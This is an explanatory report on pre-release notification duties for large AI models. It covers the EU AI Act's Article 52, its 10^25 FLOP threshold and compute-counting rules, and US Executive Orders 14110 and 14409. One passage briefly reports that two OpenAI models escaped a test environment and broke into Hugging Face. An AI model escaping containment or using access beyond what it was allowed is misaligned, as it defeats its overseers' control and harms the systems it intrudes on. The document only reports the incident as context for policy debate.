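# Pre-release notification duties for foundation models in the EU AI Act and US executive orders

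## What a notification duty is and which instruments contain one

A pre-release notification duty legally requires the developer of an AI model to tell a public authority about the model before its public release. The European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, contains such a duty. The United States has instead tried compulsory reports, which President Biden ordered in 2023 and President Trump ended in January 2025, and voluntary government testing before release, which Trump set up in June 2026. All three schemes are aimed at a small number of very large or very capable models, and none, as written, requires a developer to wait for official approval.

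### Models, weights and compute

A foundation model is a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks, so the same model may be used in a chatbot, a coding tool and a search engine. The AI Act's term is "general-purpose AI model". Article 3 defines it by its generality and its competence at a wide range of distinct tasks, and excludes models used only for research or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time, whether for payment or free. The Act's duties fall on the provider, which is whoever develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name.

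Training produces a very large file of numbers called weights. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines a weight as a numerical parameter that helps determine the model's outputs. The order was concerned with models that have at least tens of billions of parameters. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model or train it further to change how it behaves.

Many developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet, so they can shut a model off after releasing it. The US company Anthropic did this on 12 June 2026, after the Commerce Department barred it from giving foreigners access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for everybody (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). About two weeks later the department relaxed the controls and, according to Fortune (2026), Anthropic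 restored access to Fable worldwide.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and run copies without the developer's servers or consent. A government could order the developer to delete the original posting, but the copies would still work. An authority therefore has to take any action on the model itself, as opposed to the world around it, before the developer publishes the weights.

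Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are calculations on numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. Lawmakers like this measure because a developer can work it out in advance. The AI Act presumes that a model belongs in its stricter class if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Executive Order 14110 set a provisional threshold for most models of 10^26 FLOP, ten times higher.

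### Notification, reporting, access and licence

A government can ask a developer for four different things, which public debate tends to conflate. Notification means telling the government that a model exists or is planned, reporting means continuing to provide information about it, access means letting the government test it, and a licence means waiting for the government's approval.

Saltmarsh, a hypothetical company, plans to train a model called Plover with 3 × 10^25 FLOP from March to June and publish the weights on 1 September.

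If the law requires only notification, Saltmarsh just has to send the authority a notice that Plover will pass the threshold, with the figures that show it. It does this in February, when it reserves the chips, because its engineers can already see that Plover will pass. It then trains and publishes the model on schedule. The authority knows that Plover is coming and roughly how big it is, but not yet what it can do.

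Under a reporting duty, Saltmarsh writes to officials repeatedly. In April it describes the training run and how it protects the computers from intruders. In July it reports who holds the finished weights and the results of its red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack the system to find its flaws before others do. Officials may reply with questions. They learn much more than they would from a bare notice, but all of their information comes from Saltmarsh.

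Access lets officials test the model themselves. Saltmarsh gives government testers a working copy of Plover at the start of August. If the testers find that Plover can break into a program that many hospitals run, they can warn the program's maker, who has until 1 September to repair it. They can also ask Saltmarsh to delay the release, but Saltmarsh can refuse.

Under a licence it cannot. The company files an application, and Plover stays unpublished until the authority grants it.

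The quickest way to tell a licence from the other duties is to ask whether the release can go ahead if officials never reply. Plover could still come out on 1 September under a notification, reporting or access duty, but not under a licence.

These labels describe only what a developer must do before release, not everything the government could do to that developer. In practice, a government that receives notices may also have the power to restrict a model, under the same law or an older one, and a developer who knows this will read a polite request with that power in mind.

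### The four instruments

Article 52 of the AI Act contains the EU duty, which covers systemic-risk models, a more strictly regulated class of models whose capabilities could do serious harm across the EU market. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, which gives the text as of July 2026, a provider must notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after its model meets the condition for this class, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. If the provider does not notify the Commission, the Commission may decide on its own to put the model in this class, which is called designation.

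Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports "on an ongoing basis" from companies developing what it called dual-use foundation models, broadly capable models that could seriously threaten security or public health. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950. In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule that would have required companies to report quarterly and answer the bureau's questions, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*.

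The same order directed another Commerce agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), to study models with widely available weights. Its July 2024 report imposed no duties. According to NTIA's *FACT SHEET* (2024), the report recommends that the government monitor open-weight models for emerging risks, refrain from restricting those then available, and maintain its ability to act later.

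Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Under the order, developers may voluntarily give the government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The details are in a framework that the administration had still not published in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing, reports that before the order, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let the US National Institute of Standards and Technology see major new models before and after release.

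Of the four documents, only the AI Act contains a notification duty in the strict sense, and it is also the only one with a binding duty still in force. Executive Order 14110 created a much broader reporting duty that included notification. Executive Order 14409 offers access but does not require developers to take part. At 3 × 10^25 FLOP, Saltmarsh's hypothetical model would have required notification under the AI Act but fallen below the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110.

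| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 |
| 30 July 2024 | The NTIA recommends monitoring open-weight models and not restricting them for the time being |
| August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 11 September 2024 | BIS publishes its draft reporting rule |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 |
| 2 August 2025 | The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose AI models begin to apply |
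| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gains the power to enforce those duties |

Providers of general-purpose AI models have had duties under the EU AI Act since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes the year between as an adaptation period. On 24 August 2026, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

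### Why governments want early notice

One reason for requiring notification before release is to give defenders time to prepare. If a model is good at finding flaws in software, early access lets hospitals, banks and the makers of their software repair some of those flaws before attackers have the same tool. The Congressional Research Service gives this as the purpose of the review window in Executive Order 14409, which gives agencies time to probe a model for offensive and defensive uses before the public has it. In the same briefing, it warns that the window may be too short to identify the risks and does nothing about a developer who declines to take part.

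The other reason is to know what companies are building. The AI Act's *Recital 112*, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the law, says that a notice helps the AI Office anticipate the arrival of systemic-risk models and lets providers start talking to it early. The recital calls this especially important for models that providers plan to release as open source, because compliance measures may be harder to carry out after release. The argument for the BIS draft rule in the US was similar. According to the announcement quoted in ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Department Proposes Reporting Requirement for AI Model Developers*, the rule would help the government "keep pace" with the technology.

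Without direct notice, officials fall back on what companies publish, as happened in July 2026. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. A notice under Article 52 would not have prevented or even described the break-in, because it covers a model's existence and size, not its conduct. But Benifei's complaint is the general argument for notifying authorities directly.

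The two reasons call for different schemes. A short notice can be very useful to an authority that wants to know what is coming, provided it arrives early. To prepare defences, an authority needs to know what the model can do, which requires test results or the model itself.

### What critics worry about

The most ordinary objection is the burden on companies. An Article 52 notice need only contain the information that shows the model meets the condition, which the provider already has. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024) summarizes the BIS draft rule as covering more, namely development details, ownership and cybersecurity. Giving the government access can take time as well as paperwork. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), the law firm Skadden tells developers to consider whether their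 release schedules should allow for up to 30 days of government access. When competitors release new models every few months, that is a real burden, and it probably weighs more on a small firm than on a large one.

Leaks are another risk, because a government that collects unreleased models, or detailed accounts of them, becomes a target for break-ins. The Congressional Research Service raises this concern about the model details and threat data that Executive Order 14409 would concentrate in federal systems. The order makes access subject to confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider-risk requirements, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that under the unpublished framework the models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them. The danger grows with the amount a company hands over, since a two-page notice about Plover would interest a competitor, but an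 intelligence service would be interested in the model's weights a month before release.

The most discussed worry is that a duty to notify will become a requirement to get permission. Section 3(c) of Executive Order 14409 says that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) reads the clause as ruling out "an FDA for AI" (the FDA approves new medicines in the United States), but notes that the order also has agencies build the benchmark that a mandatory regime would need. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics, who liked much of the order, warned on the day it was signed that the review could still become a gatekeeping regime that favours incumbents (*White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*, 2026).

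The export controls on Anthropic's models came ten days later. On 26 June, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) cites the two events as confirmation that the order had created a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Conner reaches much the same view in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, though he allows that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

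The Anthropic case is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the Commerce Department acted under export controls, a separate power it could have used even if Trump had never signed the order. GPT-5.6 fits the charge better. OpenAI said it had previewed the model's capabilities to the government before launch and was limiting the launch at the government's request, which is the path from access to permission that the critics describe. Nobody compelled OpenAI, but two weeks earlier it had seen the government's export controls, imposed over security concerns, lead a competitor to switch off its newest models.

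Congress may still settle the matter through public legislation. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September 2026 on a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models.

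## How the EU compute threshold decides which models must be notified

Providers have to notify the European Commission only about systemic-risk models. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model normally falls into this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3 defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. A model also qualifies if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

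The definition of high-impact capabilities is hard to apply to a model that is still being planned, because the provider would have to predict what the model will be able to do after training and compare it with rival models that are improving in the meantime. Article 51 therefore presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, but must provide the evidence.

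This presumption almost entirely determines whether a provider must notify. Article 51 also mentions indicators and benchmarks for evaluating capabilities directly, but the European Commission does not appear to have specified any. Until it does, according to its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), only compute can trigger a notice, except under a special rule for companies that modify other providers' models. A provider that matched the world's best models using 8 × 10^24 FLOP would not have to notify anyone on the Commission's reading, even though its model would seem to fit the definition in Article 3. The guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

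A model also has to be general-purpose. Under the Commission's rule of thumb, a model qualifies if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or generate images or video from text. The Commission excludes narrow models, such as those that can only transcribe speech, play chess or predict the weather, so they stay outside the systemic-risk class however much compute is used to train them.

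### Pressure to change the threshold

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, for example because algorithms or hardware have become more efficient. The Commission could raise or lower the threshold or add other criteria through a delegated act, which lets it change details of a law without the full legislative process.

The Commission does not seem to have used this power as of early December 2026. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, still sets the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations.

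The EU's lawmakers also left the compute threshold unchanged when they amended the AI Act in July 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones the duties for high-risk AI systems, among other changes, but does not amend Articles 51 to 55, which contain the classification rules, the duty to notify and the main duties of model providers.

The omission was probably deliberate. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission preferred to keep the issue separate from its wider simplification of digital law, since it could change the threshold on its own.

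The Commission has been slow to update the threshold. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal Commission note that made reviewing the compute threshold a priority for the year and gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the following months. The European Commission's undated web page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as "currently under review". For now, providers planning a model have to use the existing threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations.

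### What counts towards the total

The threshold applies to cumulative compute, so a provider cannot report only its largest training run. Under Recital 111 of the Act, the total includes compute used for everything done before deployment to make the model more capable. The recital gives three examples: pre-training, the long initial run in which the model learns from an enormous body of text and other data; synthetic data generation, in which a model writes training material; and fine-tuning, further training that adjusts the model afterwards.

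Under the European Commission's guidelines, providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to a model's capabilities. A provider that builds a model from existing weights, for instance by merging two models, has to include the compute used to produce those weights. All operations count equally, so training in a lower-precision number format to save time doesn't reduce the total.

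A provider that trains on only part of the synthetic data it generates must count the compute used to generate all of it. For example, if it generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100, because it needed the other 90 to find the 10. But if an experiment with synthetic data fails and the provider discards all the results, none of that compute counts. The Commission reasons that such an experiment improves the model only through what the staff learn from it. Compute for publicly accessible synthetic data does not count either, since a provider may be unable to tell it apart from other data on the internet.

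Providers can leave out several other things:

- evaluations and red-teaming, which measure a model without improving it
- exploratory research, even if it leads to a better training method
- the training of auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores answers during later training
- the training of a parent model in distillation, a technique in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one
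- calculations that the provider repeats only to save memory

The Commission warns that this list may change as the technology does.

The Commission treats everything from the start of the large pre-training run onwards as part of one model's lifecycle, including further training by the same provider after release. A provider therefore cannot reset the compute count by calling an improved version a new model, and a model that was under the threshold at release can cross it a year later.

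### Estimating compute

Providers may use any method of estimation that they judge to be accurate within 30%, and the Commission describes two. One starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of chips, L is how long they run in seconds, H is the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, and U is the average share of that peak the chips achieve. In one of its examples, the Commission uses Nvidia's H100 chip, with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second, and assumes that U is 50%. At those rates, 10,000 H100s running for 26 days would perform about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

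The main uncertainty in this calculation is U, the utilisation rate. If the chips in that example actually achieved 40% of their peak performance, the total would be 8.9 × 10^24 floating-point operations and the model would fall below the threshold. A provider can measure utilisation during the run, but before then it has to estimate it from earlier runs.

The other method starts from the model's design. The provider works out how many operations the model performs for each piece of training data and multiplies by the amount of data. For many language models there is a simple approximation:

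C ≈ 6 × P × D

In the formula 6 × P × D, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the words or fragments of words that the model trains on. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. In one of the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens uses 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the threshold.

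The Commission defines P as the total number of parameters, but it offers the formula only for dense models, which use every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model processes each token with only some of its parameters, called the active parameters, so using the total would count operations the model never performed. The Commission's more general instruction is to count the operations the model performs, which suggests using the active parameters for a mixture-of-experts model.

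Suppose that Saltmarsh, the hypothetical company training Plover, also builds a cheaper mixture-of-experts model called Dunlin. Dunlin has 400 billion parameters, of which 100 billion are active for any one token, and Saltmarsh pre-trains it on 15 trillion tokens. Saltmarsh then has Dunlin write 5 trillion tokens of synthetic data, keeps the best tenth for later training and deletes the rest. Writing each token takes only two operations per active parameter, because the model does not adjust its parameters as it writes.

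| Stage | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 | 9.0 × 10^24 |
| Writing synthetic data | 2 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^12 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| Fine-tuning and other later training | from hardware records | 0.8 × 10^24 |
| Total | | 1.08 × 10^25 |

Dunlin's pre-training compute alone is below the threshold. The synthetic data and later training add 1.8 × 10^24 floating-point operations, which brings the total above the threshold, so Saltmarsh has to notify the Commission.

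When a total is this close to the threshold, the details of the counting rules determine whether notice is due. If only the synthetic data that Saltmarsh kept had counted, the total would have been 9.9 × 10^24 and no notice would have been due. If Saltmarsh had published all 5 trillion tokens online, it could have argued for a total of 9.8 × 10^24, which is also below the threshold. An engineer who mistakenly used all 400 billion parameters in the formula would have got 3.6 × 10^25 for pre-training alone.

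Saltmarsh also cannot rely on the 30% margin, which sets how accurate the estimate must be and does not change the threshold. With an estimate of 1.08 × 10^25, the true figure could be anywhere from about 7.6 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25, but Saltmarsh's best estimate is over the threshold, so it should notify. The margin makes no difference for Plover, at 3 × 10^25. A provider whose estimate is slightly under the threshold does not have to notify yet, but the Commission expects it to monitor its compute closely during and after training.

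### How many models are over the line

The research group Epoch AI keeps a list of publicly disclosed models that it estimates were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. Around mid-2025 the list had 33 entries, including OpenAI's GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, Mistral Large 2 and xAI's Grok-3. Another 22 models were probably below the threshold, but Epoch AI could not rule out that they had reached it. It also looked for models of that size in audio, biology and game-playing and found none, so the exception for narrow models had made little practical difference by then.

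Candidates for the list came from recent releases by the large laboratories, the top scorers on public benchmarks, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face. If a developer had disclosed the size of its model and dataset, or its hardware and training time, compute was calculated in much the way the Commission recommends. For many other language models, it was inferred from benchmark scores. On models whose compute was already known, this second method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

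Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, and six of them lie between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25, where a small error would change the legal result. This is a limitation of the threshold. A developer can calculate its own compute fairly easily, but outsiders often can't, and that includes the AI Office until it receives a notice or demands the figures.

The number of models above the threshold must have grown since then, and two forecasts from 2025 indicate how fast. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) started with the total compute available for AI, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year. They assumed that 40% of it would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions found in data from 2017 to 2023. Most of it goes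 to the largest models. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest one used about 90% of the total.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reaches a similar result by a different method. It projects the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and training time, projects how many notable models will be released each year, and then draws that many models at random from the historical distribution of sizes. In its low scenario, investment levels off after the computing clusters then under construction. In its high scenario, many companies share in an investment boom. It gives figures for 10^26 FLOP, the level Executive Order 14110 used, while the forecast by Kumar and Manning covers both that level and the EU's.

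| Source | Date of count | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | April 2025 | about 30 | 2 |
| Epoch AI | start of 2027 (forecast) | | about 30 (10 to 80) |
| Kumar and Manning | end of 2028 (forecast) | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |
| Epoch AI | 2030 (forecast) | | 235 (61 to 528) |

Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90% intervals, while Epoch AI's run from its low scenario to its high one. The central forecasts are reasonably consistent. A smooth curve between Epoch AI's two dates gives a little under 120 models above 10^26 at the end of 2028, which is within Kumar and Manning's range. This agreement is weaker evidence of their accuracy because both forecasts use Epoch AI's database of notable models and so share its gaps, chiefly among smaller models.

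The number of notices the Commission receives could differ from both forecasts. It could be lower than Kumar and Manning's forecast because, as they point out, the AI Act does not apply to a model available only in China, for example, and companies might avoid releasing models that fall under the rules. It could also be higher, because they leave out models that count only because another company has modified them. Epoch AI counts each new training run once, so it treats DeepSeek's V3 and R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built on V3, as a single model.

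### Compute as a proxy for risk

The main advantage of using compute is that a provider can estimate it before training, when there is no model to test. Executive Order 14409 instead uses a classified threshold of cyber capability. That may be closer to what a government worries about, but officials can apply it with confidence only once they have a model to test.

A compute threshold also keeps small companies out of the stricter class without an exemption, because training a model at the threshold costs tens of millions of euros, according to a 2024 estimate by the European Commission. Compute bears some relation to what models can do, since models trained with more of it generally score better on benchmarks. When the Commission explains its lower threshold of 10^23, it calls training compute an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities, but the most suitable one at present.

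The relation between compute and capability keeps shifting as developers learn to get more out of the same compute, so a model below the threshold today may be as capable as one well above it a few years ago. Epoch AI's check of its method for estimating training compute from benchmark scores offers some evidence of this. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B had used about 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under the EU threshold, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 times too high. The Qwen error is within the method's normal range and proves little by itself, but the DeepSeek error is much larger and is in the direction one would expect if newer models make better use of compute.

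Distillation creates a more specific gap. If Saltmarsh trains a small model to imitate Plover, the 3 × 10^25 FLOP used to train Plover don't count towards the small model's total. Under the rule for private synthetic data, Saltmarsh would presumably have to count the compute Plover uses to write the training examples, but that could be a tiny fraction of the compute used to train Plover. The exclusion makes sense for a company that doesn't know how much compute went into somebody else's model, but less sense for Saltmarsh, which knows the exact figure.

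Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. Some of their ability comes from extra training, which counts toward the threshold, and some comes from extra compute each time a person uses the model. That second kind doesn't count, because Recital 111 covers only compute used before deployment. For this reason, Epoch AI declined to estimate the training compute of OpenAI's o1 and o3 from their benchmark scores. It thought the smaller versions, such as o3-mini and o4-mini, were probably under 10^25 FLOP.

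Compute at run time has since become more important. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that "agentic inference capacity", roughly the capacity to run AI agents, had grown 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for compute capacity. This suggests that a rule based only on training leaves out a fast-growing part of what AI systems can do, although the figure doesn't measure how much smarter a model becomes by thinking for longer.

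These are all ways a capable model can escape the threshold. France and Germany make the opposite complaint, also fair, that the threshold covers too many models. The largest model of 2023 in Kumar and Manning's data, Google's Gemini Ultra, used five times the threshold. By Epoch AI's estimate, Grok-3 used 46 times the threshold in early 2025. A model that only just exceeds 10^25 is no longer close to the most advanced models, which the definition in Article 3 is meant to cover.

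Raising the threshold to 10^26 floating-point operations would exclude Dunlin and Plover, but it would also exclude any unusually efficient model that matched the leaders with less compute. Lowering it would cover more of the efficient models, but also many ordinary ones.

One alternative is to define the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning estimate that 14 to 16 new models a year would fall within a factor of ten of the largest run between 2025 and 2028, with no strong upward trend. Going by their median figures, that is roughly calculated to be fewer than half of the models that would cross 10^25 over the same period. A relative threshold would be closer to the legal definition and would keep the AI Office's workload steady. But a provider would need to know how much compute its rivals had used, and they rarely publish it. It would also be odd to release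 a model from supervision because a competitor has built a bigger one, since the first model would be no less dangerous.

Article 51 sets a single compute threshold for both notification and the heavier duties for systemic-risk models, which include evaluations, incident reports and cybersecurity measures. Over-inclusion therefore matters more than it would if crossing the threshold required only a notice. In that case, a few dozen unnecessary notices would be little burden, and a low threshold would be the sensible choice. The EU could instead set a low threshold for notices and a higher one for the other duties.

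The legal scholar Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that "systemic risk" in the Act is less a concrete threshold for intervention than a stand-in for what regulators don't know about these models. That seems right at least for the 10^25 figure, since nobody has shown that models become dangerous at that point. A stand-in is a defensible way to choose which companies officials should talk to first, but it is a weaker basis for imposing costly duties.

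Defenders of the threshold can reply that it does not have to be precise, because the Commission can correct errors in both directions. A provider can contest the classification of an unremarkable model that exceeds the threshold. The Commission can designate a capable model that falls below it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It would apply the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. According to *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*, these include the model's size, its performance on benchmarks and how widely people use it across the EU.

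The Commission's power to designate models below the compute threshold is a good answer to the complaint that efficient or distilled models escape the stricter class, but it does much less to ensure early notice. Providers of these models have no duty to announce them, so the Commission has to find them itself. The best evidence for a designation, benchmark results and user numbers, mostly appears after release. The AI Office could search leaderboards and download counts, as Epoch AI's staff did, but by the time an open-weight model shows up there, people already have copies of it.

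## When the EU notice is due and what it must contain

Article 52(1) of the AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission "without delay" and at the latest within two weeks. The two weeks start when the model meets the requirement for the systemic-risk class or when "it becomes known that it will be met". For now, the requirement is in practice the threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

### The wording of the deadline

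A provider must send the notice without delay, and within two weeks at the latest. The notice contains little more than a compute estimate, so a provider that has finished its estimate would struggle to justify waiting most of the two weeks. The Commission repeats "without delay" in its guidelines without defining it, so it is somewhat unclear how much sooner than two weeks a provider must notify.

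When both events happen, the deadline must run from the earlier one, although the Act does not say so explicitly. Otherwise, a company that knew in advance that its model would cross the threshold could wait until it did, and the words about advance knowledge would have no effect.

The two-week notice period starts when the model crosses the threshold, even if nobody notices. Suppose a company audits its records on day 100 of a project and finds that its engineers forgot to count some synthetic data, so that the model crossed on day 40. On the wording of Article 52, the notice was due by day 54 and is 46 days late.

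Advance knowledge is a vaguer trigger, because the article does not specify who has to know or how sure they must be. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider may have to notify before training is complete if it "can reasonably foresee" that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet the requirement. This goes further than the Act's own words, since a company can foresee a likely outcome without knowing that it will happen. Suppose Saltmarsh has ordered enough chips to take its next run over the threshold, but the supplier may deliver only half of them. Saltmarsh should probably notify now on the Commission's reading, though it could wait for the delivery on a literal reading of the Act.

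*Recital 112* explains the early trigger. Training a large model takes considerable planning, and companies allocate computing resources up front, so they can tell before training ends that a model will pass the threshold. The Commission therefore tells providers to estimate their total compute before starting the large pre-training run. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two-week notification period begins. If it is lower, the provider must keep monitoring its compute and notify if the forecast rises above the threshold.

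A notice can be due before the model exists. Article 52 has no procedure for withdrawing a notice, even if the company later cancels the training run and never produces the model.

The duty took effect on 2 August 2025. The Commission expected a notice by 16 August from every provider that had trained, was training or was planning a systemic-risk model for release after 2 August, although it could not yet fine those that failed to notify. Providers whose models were already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act.

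### A worked timeline

Saltmarsh's next model, Curlew, shows how much the starting event matters. Its training run begins on day 0 and uses 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP a day for 80 days, or 2 × 10^25 in all. The run crosses the 10^25 threshold on day 40, and Saltmarsh releases Curlew on day 130.

| What starts the clock | Day it starts | Notice due by | Days before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saltmarsh fixes its plan when it reserves the chips | −30 | −16 | 146 |
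| Saltmarsh knows from its plan as the run begins | 0 | 14 | 116 |
| Saltmarsh plans a 36-day run, then decides to extend it | 30 | 44 | 86 |
| Saltmarsh learns only at the crossing | 40 | 54 | 76 |

If Saltmarsh knows on day 0 that Curlew will cross the compute threshold, the Commission hears about the model at least 116 days before the public can use it. If Saltmarsh learns only when Curlew crosses the threshold, the Commission may hear 40 days later. A careful provider should rarely learn this late, because checking its compute once a week would show the threshold coming at least a few days ahead. Learning only at the crossing suggests poor records or a run with no planned end.

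The lead time is R − K − 14, where R is the day of release and K is the day the clock starts. K can be no later than the day of the crossing, which comes sooner on a bigger cluster. With ten times as many chips, Curlew would cross on day 4, so the Commission would be notified at most four days later than if the notice were based on what Saltmarsh knew on day 0. For the largest companies, the lead time therefore depends mostly on how long they take from the start of a run to release.

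The European Commission's July 2026 text of Article 52 contains no waiting period, so a provider such as Saltmarsh can file its notice and release the model the same day without hearing back. The two weeks are the company's deadline for filing. Other duties for systemic-risk models, such as evaluation and cybersecurity, do take time to carry out.

The two-week limit also doesn't guarantee any minimum warning before release, because it doesn't depend on the release date. If Saltmarsh learned of the crossing on day 40, stopped training on day 42 and released Curlew on day 47, a notice on day 54 would arrive a week after the release and still be within the limit, though Saltmarsh would have trouble arguing that it had acted without delay. If a model is under the threshold at release and crosses it later through further training, the first notice may come long after release.

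### What the notice contains and how to file it

Article 52(1) asks for the information needed to show that the model has met the requirement. For a notice triggered by compute, the Commission's guidelines mention two items in particular:

- the estimated compute in FLOP, to two significant figures
- a description of how the provider made the estimate, including any approximations it used where it lacked precise information

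Saltmarsh's notice for Curlew could fit on a page. Saltmarsh would state the training compute, 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain that it calculated this by multiplying about 5,850 H100 chips, 80 days, the chip's peak speed and an expected utilisation of 50%. A company files the same kind of information if it modifies someone else's systemic-risk model heavily enough to become a provider itself.

The Commission's list, which is not exhaustive, omits test results, security measures, the release date and whether the provider intends to publish the weights. The last omission is odd because Recital 112 stresses early notice of open-source releases. An official who received only the minimum would know that Curlew was large but would have to ask whether it was about to become freely downloadable.

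Providers originally notified the AI Office by e-mail, at an address given in Sorbonne University's copy of the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. They must now use EU SEND, a platform for confidential documents, according to the Commission's own web page of the same title, which also links to technical guidance on filing. Providers use the same platform to submit incident reports and the longer safety reports under the Commission's voluntary code of practice. Those reports are where the AI Office can expect to find details of a model's risks.

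A provider outside the EU can file through its authorised representative, but the Act only requires it to appoint one before it places a model on the market. The notice may be due months before that, so some providers will presumably have to file it themselves.

### Arguing that a model is an exception

Under Article 52(2), a provider can attach to its notice arguments that its model exceptionally does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The Commission says in its guidelines that it will look for arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption that a model above the Act's compute threshold has high-impact capabilities.

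The most natural argument is that the model isn't capable enough to pose the relevant danger. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the date of the notice, so the standard changes over time. It also considers how far the model is above the threshold. Saltmarsh would have a reasonable case for Dunlin, its cheaper model at 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, because the largest training runs far exceed the threshold. The case for Curlew would be somewhat weaker.

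The Commission wants a provider seeking an exception to submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished. It strongly advises the provider to add any other information relevant to the model's capabilities, such as its architecture, number of parameters, training data and the tools it will be able to use. Such a provider therefore submits much more information than one that only notifies.

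A provider can also argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite having high-impact capabilities, but the Commission will not accept safeguards as the reason. Training Curlew to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks may count towards Saltmarsh's duty to reduce risk, but Curlew stays in the systemic-risk class because, in the Commission's view, the risk still exists and needs managing.

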